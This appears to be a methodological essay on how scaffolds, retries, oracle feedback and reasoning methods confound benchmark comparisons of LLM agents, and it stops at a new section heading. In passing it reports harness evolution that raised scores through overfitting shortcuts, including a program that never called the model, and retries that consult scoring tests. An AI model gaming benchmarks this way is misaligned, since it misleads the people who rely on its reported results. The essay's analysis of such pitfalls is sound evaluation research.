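# Comparing agent scaffolds with reasoning decompositions: how engineering differences distort evaluations of LLM agents

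## Scaffolds, reasoning decompositions and how one score mixes them

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to work on a task over many steps, with tools such as a search engine or a command line. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for grading the results. The usual score is the pass rate, the share of tasks the agent solves in one attempt each. Here, a "point" means a difference of one percentage point in pass rate.

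An agent's score depends on the model, how the agent reasons and the software around both. A reasoning decomposition is a rule for splitting a problem into intermediate steps or subproblems, such as drawing up a plan before acting. The scaffold is the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools, manages its context and decides when to retry or stop. A full-stack agent system combines a reasoning method with tools, retries and everything else an agent needs. Commercial examples include OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and repair software.

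Many writers use "harness" to mean scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the harness, which is the system that runs many agents through many benchmarks, and the scaffold, which is specific to each agent.

### The agent loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop its simplest form. The model receives a question and a few worked examples. It writes a thought, which is a line of free text, and then an action. The program carries out the action and appends the result to the text, the model reads the longer text, and the cycle repeats. For HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, the model had only three actions: search for a page and get its first five sentences, look up a string on that page, or finish with an answer. A thought only adds to the text the model reads next and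 has no effect on the outside world.

Even this small agent needed some supporting code. The program stopped a HotpotQA run after seven steps. If the model had not answered by then, the program could fall back on self-consistency, which samples several independent answers from one model (here 21) and takes the most common. With Google's PaLM-540B model, the loop alone got 27.4% of the questions right, slightly less than the 29.4% the same model got by reasoning step by step without tools. Self-consistency alone got 33.4%, and the loop with the fallback got 35.1%. That last score therefore reflects the fallback rule as well as the mixing of thought and action.

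Commercial agents run the same loop. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the model in Codex either answers the user or requests a tool call. The program executes the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model sends a message without a tool call. Such products differ from ReAct mostly in the amount of software around the loop.

### The main reasoning decompositions

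Chain of thought is the oldest of the methods in common use. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples with intermediate reasoning steps into the prompt, and the model then wrote out its own steps before answering. Plan-then-solve prompting asks the model for a plan first. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) replaced the instruction to think step by step with an instruction to devise a plan and carry it out, and GPT-3's average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems rose from 70.4% to 72.9%. Little besides that instruction differed between the two conditions, so the gain can be attributed to it.

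Other decompositions need a program to run them. In tree search, the model proposes several next steps and rates them, and the program can abandon a poor branch for a better one. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tried this on the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24. Ordinary code kept the five best partial solutions at each step. GPT-4 solved 74% of the games this way, compared with 4% using chain of thought.

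Reflection works across attempts. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a note on what went wrong in a failed attempt, and the program starts a new attempt with the note in the prompt. Reflection therefore requires a way to detect the failure, store the notes (usually no more than three) and restart the task. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a debate procedure in which several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a number of rounds.

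Of the reasoning decompositions, recursive calls depend most on the scaffold. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) load a long input into a Python session as a variable instead of putting it in the model's prompt. The model writes code that inspects the input, cuts it up and calls a model again on the pieces. The paper defines the method as an "inference-time scaffold", which seems right, because recursive calls need software that runs the model's code and handles its calls, while a chain of thought fits into any agent's prompt.

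The boundary between reasoning decomposition and the model has also moved. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines a reasoning model as an LLM optimised to produce intermediate reasoning traces and to verify itself more. Such a model produces some chain of thought whether or not the prompt requests it, so a "no decomposition" baseline is no longer quite what it was in 2022.

### What a scaffold contains

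Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, find a scaffold decision at each step of an ordinary agent evaluation. Most scaffolds have some version of the following parts.

- Prompt construction. Before the user's request, Codex gives the model its general instructions, the tool definitions, a description of what it may touch, any instructions from the user's own files and the current working directory.
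- Tools, such as a shell, a file editor or web search, together with the permissions that govern them.
- Retries after an error, a malformed reply or a failed attempt.
- Routing, the choice of which model handles which call. In their main experiments Zhang, Kraska and Khattab used GPT-5 for the top-level work and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the recursive calls.
- Context management, the rules for keeping, shortening or dropping earlier parts of a long run so that it fits the model's context window (the most text it can handle in one call).
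- Checks on outputs, from parsing a tool request to running a test suite.
- Stopping rules, such as a cap on steps or on spending.

Together these can make a large difference. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold shifts GPT-5's score on one coding benchmark by up to 11 points. Prompt construction also seems to have misled researchers about why ReAct works. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) examined sequential tasks such as those of AlfWorld, a text game set in a household. It traced ReAct's performance to worked examples that closely resembled the test problem, not to the alternation of reasoning and action or the content of the reasoning.

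### One repair task, step by step

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude Code, follows the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" from start to finish. The model uses about the simplest reasoning method possible, choosing each step based on the last result. The table shows where that method determined what happened and where the scaffold did.

| What happens | Decided by |
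|---|---|
| The program sends the model the request, along with its standing instructions, the tool definitions and the conversation so far | Scaffold |
| The model asks to run the test suite before anything else | Reasoning method |
| The program checks that the command is permitted, runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures | Scaffold |
| The model asks to read the faulty file and its tests | Reasoning method |
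| The program fetches both files, at the same time if it can, since reading changes nothing | Scaffold |
| The model edits the file and asks for the tests again; all three pass | Reasoning method |
| The model replies in plain text, and the program treats a reply without a tool call as the end | Both |

The developer can cap the number of tool-using turns. A cap of two would have ended this run before the edit, with the tests still failing. A benchmark would then have recorded a failure, even though the model and its reasoning were the same.

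The model requested the second test run in this example. Another scaffold might run the tests automatically after every edit, and the same step would then be attributed to the scaffold instead of the model.

Planning is harder to classify as part of the scaffold or as a reasoning decomposition. Suppose the bug had spread over several files and the agent had written a plan before editing any of them. In the work of Wang and colleagues, planning is a reasoning decomposition prompted by a sentence. Codex has a built-in tool called "update_plan", listed beside the shell. The model chooses whether to call it and what to write, but engineers added the tool, and the scaffold carries each call forward into later prompts. Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, also has a plan mode in which the model explores and proposes a plan without editing the source files, so a permission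 setting imposes the planning. An experimenter who removes the tool or the mode to measure the scaffold also removes part of the reasoning method. There is no correct way to classify planning, so whoever runs the comparison has to choose a classification and report it.

Subagents create the same difficulty. Claude Code can hand part of a job to a subagent that has its own context window and returns only a summary. This both divides the problem into subproblems and keeps the main context short.

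### The benchmarks

Six benchmarks come up repeatedly in this literature. In HumanEval, a model writes the body of a short function from a written description. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from real GitHub issues, where the agent must change the code of an existing project and a test suite grades the change. It was the standard measure of coding agents until its publisher, OpenAI, abandoned it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites growing contamination, the leaking of test material into training data.

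OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified. Tessl's *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate* describes SWE-bench Pro as 1,865 longer tasks that Scale AI assembled from public, held-out and commercial codebases. A later OpenAI audit estimated that about 30% of these tasks are broken. In Terminal-Bench, an agent carries out tasks through a command line. In GAIA, it answers complex questions that require both web search and reasoning, and in CORE-Bench, it must reproduce the computational results of research papers.

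### Confounding

Suppose researchers test a new decomposition in a bare loop, with a shell and little else, and find that a commercial coding agent's pass rate is ten points higher. The commercial agent also retries failed commands, trims its context and uses instructions that engineers have tuned for months, so the new decomposition might be better and still score lower. If the new decomposition had scored higher, the reason might have been that the commercial agent was set up badly for the task. The comparison is confounded because the decomposition and the scaffold change together, so the difference in pass rate can't be credited to either one.

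A little notation makes the difficulty plain. Zhang, Xu and colleagues write B(M, H) for the benchmark score of model M under harness H, where H covers everything around the model. Separating the reasoning method R from the rest of the scaffold S gives B(M, R, S). The paper in the example reports

B(M, R_new, S_bare) − B(M, R_product, S_product),

and the quantity it wants is the difference between R_new and R_product with S held fixed. If the commercial agent also runs on a different model, all three terms change at once. Comparisons between models suffer in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues looked at earlier results on the nine benchmarks they use, and on only two of them had anyone run four or more of their models in the same scaffold.

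The experiments on recursive calls by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab are a real case, and an unusually instructive one because they include so many baselines. They report that their method on GPT-5 beats Claude Code by a median of 13% across four tests with long inputs. Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.1 because its makers designed it around their own models, so the two systems differ in model, method and scaffold. They also tested OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, on GPT-5.

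| System | Model | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, input in a file | Claude Opus 4.1 | 62.0 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 6.5 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | GPT-5 | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive method, recursion off | GPT-5 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive method, one level of recursion | GPT-5 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about a code repository, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers are scattered among 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires the agent to classify nearly every entry in a long list. OOLONG-Pairs requires it to compare nearly every pair of entries, and its scores combine precision and recall instead of counting tasks solved.

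The same calculation gives a median lead of about 2% over OpenCode, and the recursive method is behind on two of the four tests. The change of model may not account for the whole drop from 13%, because the scaffold also changed from Claude Code to OpenCode. The way the input reaches the agent matters even more. Claude Code scored 12.0 on CodeQA with the input pasted into its prompt and 62.0 with the input in a file. A paper that had run only the pasted version would have reported a 50-point lead for recursion.

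On OOLONG-Pairs, the recursive method scores 58.0 and OpenCode scores 4.8. With recursion switched off, the recursive method's software still scores 43.9, so about 39 of the 53 points in its lead must come from other differences between the two systems, such as the Python session or the instructions in the prompt.

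## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

A confounded comparison can still be useful to a buyer. A company choosing between two coding agents wants to know which one fixes more of its bugs for the money, and it doesn't need to know whether the difference comes from the reasoning method or the retries. A researcher who wants to know whether the reasoning method works learns very little from the same two scores. Evaluators therefore have to decide which question they want to answer before they choose the systems.

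Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out that people read a single agent score as a property of the model, as a measure of the field's progress on a benchmark, or as a property of the whole agent. They argue that only the last reading is well defined, because the other two require separating the model from its harness first. Scores for reasoning methods have the same problem.

### The questions as differences of scores

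Let S(m, r, s, b) be the score of model m with reasoning method r in scaffold s at budget b, where the budget is the amount of model calls, tokens, money or time a system may use on a task. Capital S now stands for a score and small s for a scaffold.

The narrowest question is what a new method adds inside one fixed scaffold:

S(m, r_new, s, b) − S(m, r_plain, s, b)

Only the method changes. The answer holds for that scaffold, model and budget, and the gain may be different elsewhere.

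Someone who wants to recommend the method to people with many different scaffolds needs its average effect over several of them, s_1 to s_k:

(1/k) × Σ_j [S(m, r_new, s_j, b) − S(m, r_plain, s_j, b)]

The two methods are compared within each scaffold, so a good scaffold can't favour one of them. Choosing the scaffolds is harder. Three close variants of one open-source agent would count three times in the average, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to measure how different two scaffolds are. It is safer to publish the difference for each scaffold along with the average.

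A buyer comparing products A and B asks about whole systems:

S(m_A, r_A, s_A, b_A) − S(m_B, r_B, s_B, b_B)

Any part of the agents may differ in this comparison, because vendors sell them as complete systems. The comparison is fair as a guide to buying, but it becomes misleading when someone uses the difference to draw a conclusion about r.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a team tests a new decomposition in a minimal scaffold and gets a pass rate of 50% (all numbers here are invented). A plain agent loop in a rich scaffold gets 58% with the same model and budget, so the decomposition seems to be 8 points worse. The team then tests the decomposition in the rich scaffold and the plain loop in the minimal one.

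| | Minimal scaffold | Rich scaffold | Gain from the rich scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 44 | 58 | +14 |
| Decomposition | 50 | 61 | +11 |
| Gain from the decomposition | +6 | +3 | −3 (interaction) |

The decomposition helps in both scaffolds. It seemed to lose because the original comparison subtracted the effect of the scaffold from the effect of the method:

50 − 58 = (50 − 44) − (58 − 44) = 6 − 14 = −8

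The same −8 also comes out by way of the other missing cell:

50 − 58 = (61 − 58) − (61 − 50) = 3 − 11 = −8

Both calculations are correct, but the method's gain is 6 points in one and 3 in the other. They differ because the factors interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The interaction here is (61 − 58) − (50 − 44) = −3. If the two gains had added up, the decomposition would have scored 64 in the rich scaffold instead of 61. Perhaps the rich scaffold runs the tests after every edit and catches some of the mistakes that the decomposition would have prevented. Or perhaps the tasks that the plain loop still fails in the rich scaffold are too hard for either method. The table isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

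Which result matters now depends on what the comparison is meant to show. The method adds 6 points in the minimal scaffold and 3 in the rich one, an average of 4.5 if the two count equally. If nine users in ten have something like the rich scaffold, a weighted average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.3 is a better estimate of the gain they can expect. A buyer who can only have one of the two original systems should still choose the one that scored 58, if the prices are the same.

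A team that can do only one of the missing runs should choose based on which scaffold it cares about. The run that scores 44 is needed to measure the method's effect in the minimal scaffold, and the run that scores 61 is needed to measure it in the rich one. Estimating the interaction requires all four scores and, because each is noisy, more data than estimating either effect alone.

Researchers can use intermediate systems to split up a gain in other ways. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, did this for harness evolution, in which an AI agent repeatedly rewrites the software around a fixed model to raise its benchmark score. They added two systems between the original harness and the evolved one. One was the original harness with as much computation as the evolved harness used, for example ten runs and a majority vote. The other was the evolved harness with any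 shortcuts they had detected switched off, such as a list of likely answers. The gain then splits exactly:

S(evolved) − S(original) = overfitting + extra computation + remainder

- Overfitting = S(evolved) − S(evolved, shortcuts off)
- Extra computation = S(original, more computation) − S(original)
- Remainder = S(evolved, shortcuts off) − S(original, more computation)

In the 21 settings with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of it on average and extra computation for 14%, so a better design could have contributed at most about a third. In the household game ALFWorld, one evolved harness raised a very small model's score by 100 points, to a perfect result, with a program that never called the model. The two-by-two table makes a weakness in this split easy to see. Ding and colleagues measured the value of extra computation only in the original harness, so any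 interaction between computation and design is counted in the remainder.

### Evaluation for research and for procurement

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between evaluation for scientific questions and evaluation for procurement decisions. Researchers want to know which changes improve accuracy, while product developers want to know which model or agent to use. The paper excludes dollar costs from scientific evaluation because prices fall over time and large providers may be able to charge less for the same work. Buyers pay those prices, so an evaluation for procurement should measure dollar cost. Substitutes for dollar cost can mislead buyers. For example, Mistral promoted a model with a chart that used active parameters (those the model uses to process each token) as a stand-in for cost. The chart made Mixtral 8x7B look about as expensive as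 Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

Research comparisons still need a budget. Kapoor and colleagues insist on this even for people who don't care about cost, because an agent can often raise its accuracy just by trying again. The budget can be set in tokens or model calls for research, but should be set in money for procurement. Kapoor and colleagues also recommend publishing token counts with the dollar costs of a procurement evaluation, so that readers can recalculate the costs at current prices.

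Kapoor and colleagues use NovelQA, a set of questions about whole novels, as an example of a benchmark that suits one purpose and misleads for the other. A system receives the novel and then all the questions about it at once. Someone using a product would probably ask one question at a time, and a model that reads the entire book would then have to process it again for every question. Retrieval instead finds the relevant passages and gives the model only those. The two approaches were about equally accurate. Retrieval cost half as much as reading the whole book under NovelQA's procedure, but less than a twentieth as much when questions were asked one by one.

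A buyer also has to put a price on mistakes. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested additions to a minimal customer-service agent for a simulated shop and valued each addition as

V × (rise in success rate) + L × (fall in false passes) − added cost

where V is the value of a success and L is the loss from a false pass, a wrong result that the system accepts as complete. One addition was a prewritten plan for each task. It raised the success rate from 37.9% to 48.1% and lowered false passes from 58.3% to 50.2%, at practically no extra cost. Another was a final check, in which the model reviewed the finished conversation and could reject the result. In 229 runs the check stopped 83 false passes but also withheld 16 correct results, for less than a cent per run.

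Whether the plan or the check is the better purchase depends on the cost of a false pass, even when the agents and their results stay the same. Suppose a success is worth $5. If a false pass costs $1, the plan is worth about 59 cents per task and the check roughly breaks even. If a false pass costs $10, the plan is worth $1.32 and the check about $3.27. These rough figures come from pooled runs and count a withheld correct result as a lost success, which the paper's own success measure does not.

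### The objection that the agent is one thing

An engineer might object that separating the reasoning method from the scaffold is artificial, because nobody deploys a reasoning method on its own. The scaffold determines what the model sees at every step, so a method has no behaviour until a scaffold runs it.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues consider this objection for models and harnesses, and they accept it as a description of deployment. But they reply that deployment and attribution are different questions. A better harness is a real gain for people deploying an agent, because they are improving the whole system, but people comparing models need to isolate the model's contribution. The reply applies equally well to reasoning methods, because researchers who publish a decomposition are inviting others to use it in their own scaffolds, without the rest of the original system.

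The objection is stronger when interactions are large. If a method gains 10 points in one scaffold and loses 10 in another, its average effect of zero describes neither case. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that harness rankings change across models and benchmarks. Even for a single model, the harness with the best task performance may not be the one that runs most reliably. The paper proposes crossing models with harnesses and examining particular pairings, which seems more sensible than giving up on attribution. Some pairings are impossible, though, because a vendor may not let outsiders run its scaffold with another method. A comparison with such a product can only support a conclusion about the whole system.

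Components also can't be separated when one prompt serves several functions. Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, define a component's contribution as the full system's score minus the score with that component removed or replaced by something neutral. This works when the component is a separate piece of software, but many agents use a single model call to update beliefs, propose an action, reflect on errors and revise the plan. Deleting the instruction to reflect may also change the proposed actions, so the difference in score doesn't measure reflection alone.

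Jung and Son built an agent for a noisy version of the game Battleship out of separate layers. Adding a planning layer to one that tracked beliefs about the ships raised the win rate from 50.0% to 74.1% over 54 games, without any calls to a language model. This difference shows what planning contributes when belief tracking is the only other layer. Planning may contribute a different amount when the agent also has layers for reflection and revision, since the win rate with all four was only 54% to 57%. Measuring that contribution would require a version with the other three layers but no planning.

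### Methods that need their own machinery

Some reasoning methods can't run in a bare loop. Tree search needs something to score its branches, and recursive calling needs code to manage the calls. If an experimenter treats these parts as scaffold and excludes them from the comparison, there is no method left to test. If the experimenter includes them in the method but gives the baseline no equivalent, the measured difference includes any improvement the parts could have produced by themselves.

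A practical definition of a method includes its decision rule and every part the rule needs to operate. Tree search needs a way to score branches but doesn't need a web browser, so the scorer is part of the method and should be included in every scaffold where the method is tested. The baseline should then get the same budget and any of the same parts it can use. These additions may make it more than a plain loop, so a plain loop is also worth running as a separate baseline for the method and its parts together.

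In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) divided an agent into a generator that proposes steps, a discriminator that judges them and a planning method that controls the two. Their baseline was re-ranking, which samples several complete answers and returns the one the discriminator rates highest. They used the correct answers to database and arithmetic problems to simulate discriminators of different accuracy. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the discriminator's accuracy was 80% or below, and did better only at about 90%. The effect of the planning method therefore depends on the discriminator, and a paper that tests a search method should describe both with equal care.

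Giving the baseline the scorer can change which method appears to win. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested a small mathematics model on 23 sets of problems and used a second model, the scorer, to rate its reasoning steps.

| Method | Uses the scorer | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among eight solutions | No | 71.4 |
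| Best of eight solutions, by final rating | Yes | 72.7 |
| Beam search, which keeps the best partial solutions | Yes | 71.9 |

Beam search scores 0.5 points above the majority vote and 0.8 points below the best-of-eight baseline. Both gaps are too small to show much about search, and the 0.8-point deficit is not statistically significant. But a paper with only the majority vote as its baseline could have reported a small gain from search, even though the scorer alone produced a larger one.

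The scorer also uses up part of the budget. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, finds that comparisons across papers mix up the size of the model, the cost of evaluating branches and the cost of verifying answers. It proposes reporting these costs separately, along with running time, and approximates the computation per problem as

C_total ≈ 2 × P_policy × T_policy + 2 × P_eval × T_eval + C_verify

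P is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens, for both the model that writes the solution (the policy) and the model that evaluates it. C_verify is the compute used for other checks. If the two models are the same size and process the same number of tokens, evaluation takes as much compute as generation, so counting only the policy's tokens leaves out half of the two models' compute.

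The matching baseline for recursive calling is the method's Python session with recursion switched off. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab ran this baseline and also ran each model alone, with the input in its prompt, so their results separate the effect of the session from that of recursion.

| Model and test | Model alone | Session without recursion | One level of recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
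| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |

On CodeQA, the whole package raises GPT-5's score by 38 points, with 34 coming from the session and only 4 from recursion. Part of the 34 comes from inputs too long for GPT-5's context window. On OOLONG, the session alone lowers GPT-5's score by 8 points, and recursion then adds 20. Recursion lowers Qwen3-Coder's score on CodeQA by 10 points. The researchers found many syntax errors in that model's code and blame them for its worse average results at greater recursion depths. The 38-point gain from the package and the 4-point gain from recursion are both legitimate findings about GPT-5 on CodeQA, so a paper needs to make clear which one it is claiming. For GPT-5, even the baseline with recursion off isn't a perfect match, because the recursive calls add GPT-5-mini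 as a second model.

Extra text in the prompt can also need a matching baseline. To test their prewritten plans, Zhang, Xu and Chen gave other runs a sham plan made of shuffled words from the shop's policy, with the same word count and wrapper. In 265 matched pairs of runs, the success rate was 7.2 points higher with the real plans than with the sham plans, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 13.4. The sham plans did about as well as no plan, so the shuffled text probably wasn't harming the agent. Comparing real plans with sham ones controls for the amount of text but not for its readability, since the shuffled words made no sense. It also tests the plans the agent was given, not its own ability to plan.

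Removing a planning tool raises a similar problem. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed such a tool along with its instructions and reminders. They describe the result as the effect of "this persistent planning scaffold", not of planning as a general strategy. A model without the tool can still plan in its ordinary reasoning. If its pass rate stays the same, the experiment shows that the model didn't need the tool, but not whether it needed to plan.

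## Retries, test feedback and switching between models

Retries are easy to mistake for better reasoning. A system can make five complete attempts at a task, then submit one that passes a check as its only answer. The benchmark counts this as a single attempt, even if the plain agent in the same comparison tried only once.

### How repeated attempts raise a score

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a perfect check recognises a correct answer. The system fails only if all k attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^k. Its chance of success is therefore

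1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula works for one task at a time. Using a benchmark's average pass rate usually gives far too high a result, because real tasks differ in difficulty. If p is 0.9 for half of a benchmark's tasks and 0.1 for the other half, one try gives an average of 50%. Five tries solve practically all the easy tasks and 1 − 0.9^5 = 41% of the hard ones, for a score of about 70%. Putting the 50% average into the formula would give 97%.

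| Tries | All tasks p = 0.5, perfect check | Half 0.9 and half 0.1, perfect check | Half 0.9 and half 0.1, check accepts 10% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 75.0 | 59.0 | 58.1 |
| 5 | 96.9 | 70.5 | 66.6 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 82.6 | 72.6 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 100 | 75.8 |

Real models show the same gap. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examines 128 mathematics problems that Llama-3-8B solved 27% of the time on average. If the problems were all equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them. The figure calculated from each problem's measured solve rate is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

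The last column of the table uses Iyengar's extension of the formula to imperfect checks. Let τ be the share of correct answers that the check accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). The chance of submitting a correct answer within k tries is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

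The ratio a/s is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and the second factor is the chance that the check accepts at least one answer. Extra tries raise only the second factor, which cannot exceed 1, so the share of tasks solved cannot exceed a/s. For the hard tasks in the table, a = 0.1 and s = 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19, so the system can solve at most 53% of them.

This ceiling can keep a weak model below a strong one no matter how often the weak model retries. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) accepted programs that passed HumanEval's original tests, then used a much longer set of tests to judge whether those programs were correct. For many weaker models, the accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. When the researchers also counted the harm done by accepting a wrong program, the best number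 of attempts was often five or fewer, even with free computation.

Evaluators need to measure the check's errors separately for each model. Iyengar found that 31% of GPT-4o's wrong HumanEval programs passed the original tests, compared with 1.5% for the much weaker Vicuna-7B. This can be reconciled with the results of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong. That share can be large for a weak model even if only a small fraction of its wrong programs pass, because it writes so many of them.

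Attempts within one conversation aren't independent either. *ReAPO* (2026) describes a training method in which the model sees its failed answer, a message that the answer is wrong, and an instruction to try another strategy. Even before this training, the model needed substantially fewer attempts to reach a given success rate when prompted this way than when sampled independently. A baseline for a system that retries this way should therefore include the same message.

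### The HumanEval experiment

HumanEval's problem descriptions come with a few example tests. For *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues took three published agents that run their code on such tests and react when it fails. LDB debugs the program by following its execution step by step. LATS searches a tree of alternative programs, and Reflexion writes a note about the failure before trying again. The researchers compared these agents with three simple baselines:

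- Retry calls the same model up to five times, until a program passes the example tests. It keeps the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, at zero. Models still vary a little at that setting.
- Warming also makes up to five attempts but raises the temperature to 0.3 for the second and third and to 0.5 for the last two.
- Escalation starts with a small, cheap model, Llama-3 8B. After each failure it moves up to GPT-3.5, then Llama-3 70B and finally GPT-4.

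They ran every agent five times on all 164 problems with the models available in April 2024. The table gives the main GPT-4 results, with the lowest and highest of the five runs in brackets.

| System | Mean accuracy | Mean cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6 (87.8–90.9) | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0 (91.4–92.7) | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2 (92.1–93.9) | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0 (84.1–85.4) | $0.27 |
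| LDB | 93.3 (92.1–94.5) | $6.36 |
| Reflexion | 87.8 (86.0–90.9) | $3.90 |
| LATS | 88.0 (82.3–91.5) | $134.50 |

The best agent, LDB, was not significantly more accurate than warming. Its 0.1-point lead amounts to less than one problem, and it cost 2.6 times as much. Reflexion cost about 59% more than warming and LATS about 55 times as much, yet both had lower mean accuracy than a single attempt by GPT-4. A version of LDB that used GPT-4 to write the code and GPT-3.5 to debug it scored 91.0% and cost $2.19, which was less than warming.

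Escalation did worse than GPT-4 alone because some wrong programs from the cheaper models passed the example tests, so GPT-4 never attempted those problems. Escalation was still good value compared with LDB running entirely on GPT-3.5, which scored 80.2% and cost more than twice as much.

Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its agent with any of these three baselines on HumanEval. Researchers had credited planning, reflection and debugging with gains that plain retries might have produced. The results were similar when Kapoor and colleagues repeated the evaluation with the June 2023 versions of the GPT models, which were less likely to have been trained on the problems. Warming scored 90.6%, LDB 91.2% and Reflexion 80.2%.

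This result dates from 2024, and models have since saturated the benchmark. Even then, GPT-4 alone left only about 17 of the 164 problems unsolved, so a much better method would have had little room to improve the score. Kapoor and colleagues say that reflection and similar techniques may be useful on harder programming tasks, such as those in SWE-bench. Their experiment is good evidence that the original papers needed a retry baseline, but weak evidence about how much debugging helps on long repairs.

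### Legitimate feedback and oracle feedback

An agent may fairly use the example tests in HumanEval, since they are part of the task and a programmer who wants a function written can also supply tests. But if an agent checks its answer against the scoring tests before submitting, it has oracle feedback, which is information about correctness that it would not have in real use.

The same retry rule can be legitimate on one benchmark but depend on an oracle on another. In *Are Retrials All You Need?*, Potamitis and Arora (2025) gave several methods the same spending limit and let each retry the problems it had not solved. Plain chain of thought was more cost-efficient than tree of thoughts or Reflexion, and solved 94% of the puzzles in the Game of 24. Retries are legitimate in that game because a few lines of code can check whether an expression equals 24. On HotpotQA, however, deciding whether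 to retry requires the hidden answer. Potamitis and Arora acknowledge this limitation, and expect Reflexion and tree of thoughts to overtake the simpler methods on HumanEval with a larger budget.

Oracle feedback is appropriate when used as an upper bound. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) includes a ReAct baseline that gets one chance to correct a plan after a simulator identifies the invalid step. The paper calls this an oracle baseline and presents it as the best that prompting could achieve with perfect self-checking.

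### Self-correction without the answers

In self-correction, a model reviews its own answer and then answers again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that earlier experiments, including those with Reflexion, had used the correct labels to decide when to stop. The program ended the loop once the answer was right, so the model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and further rounds could raise its score but not lower it.

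The experiments first reproduced the gains with labels, then removed the labels so that the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. One round takes three model calls (answer, review, new answer), and two rounds take five. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA contains multiple-choice questions.

| Model and test | First answer | Up to two rounds, with labels | One round, no labels | Two rounds, no labels |
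|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Every gain disappeared, and after two rounds of review every score was lower than the first answer's. The HotpotQA figures come from only 100 questions, but GPT-3.5 answered the full sets for the other two tests. Rewording the review prompt didn't reverse the result for GPT-4-Turbo or Llama-2.

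The gains with labels may require little reasoning. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so after a wrong first answer, two random guesses among the remaining four would find the right one half the time. Guessing would therefore raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 75.8 + 24.2 / 2 = 87.9%, nearly the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers.

### Self-correction in newer models

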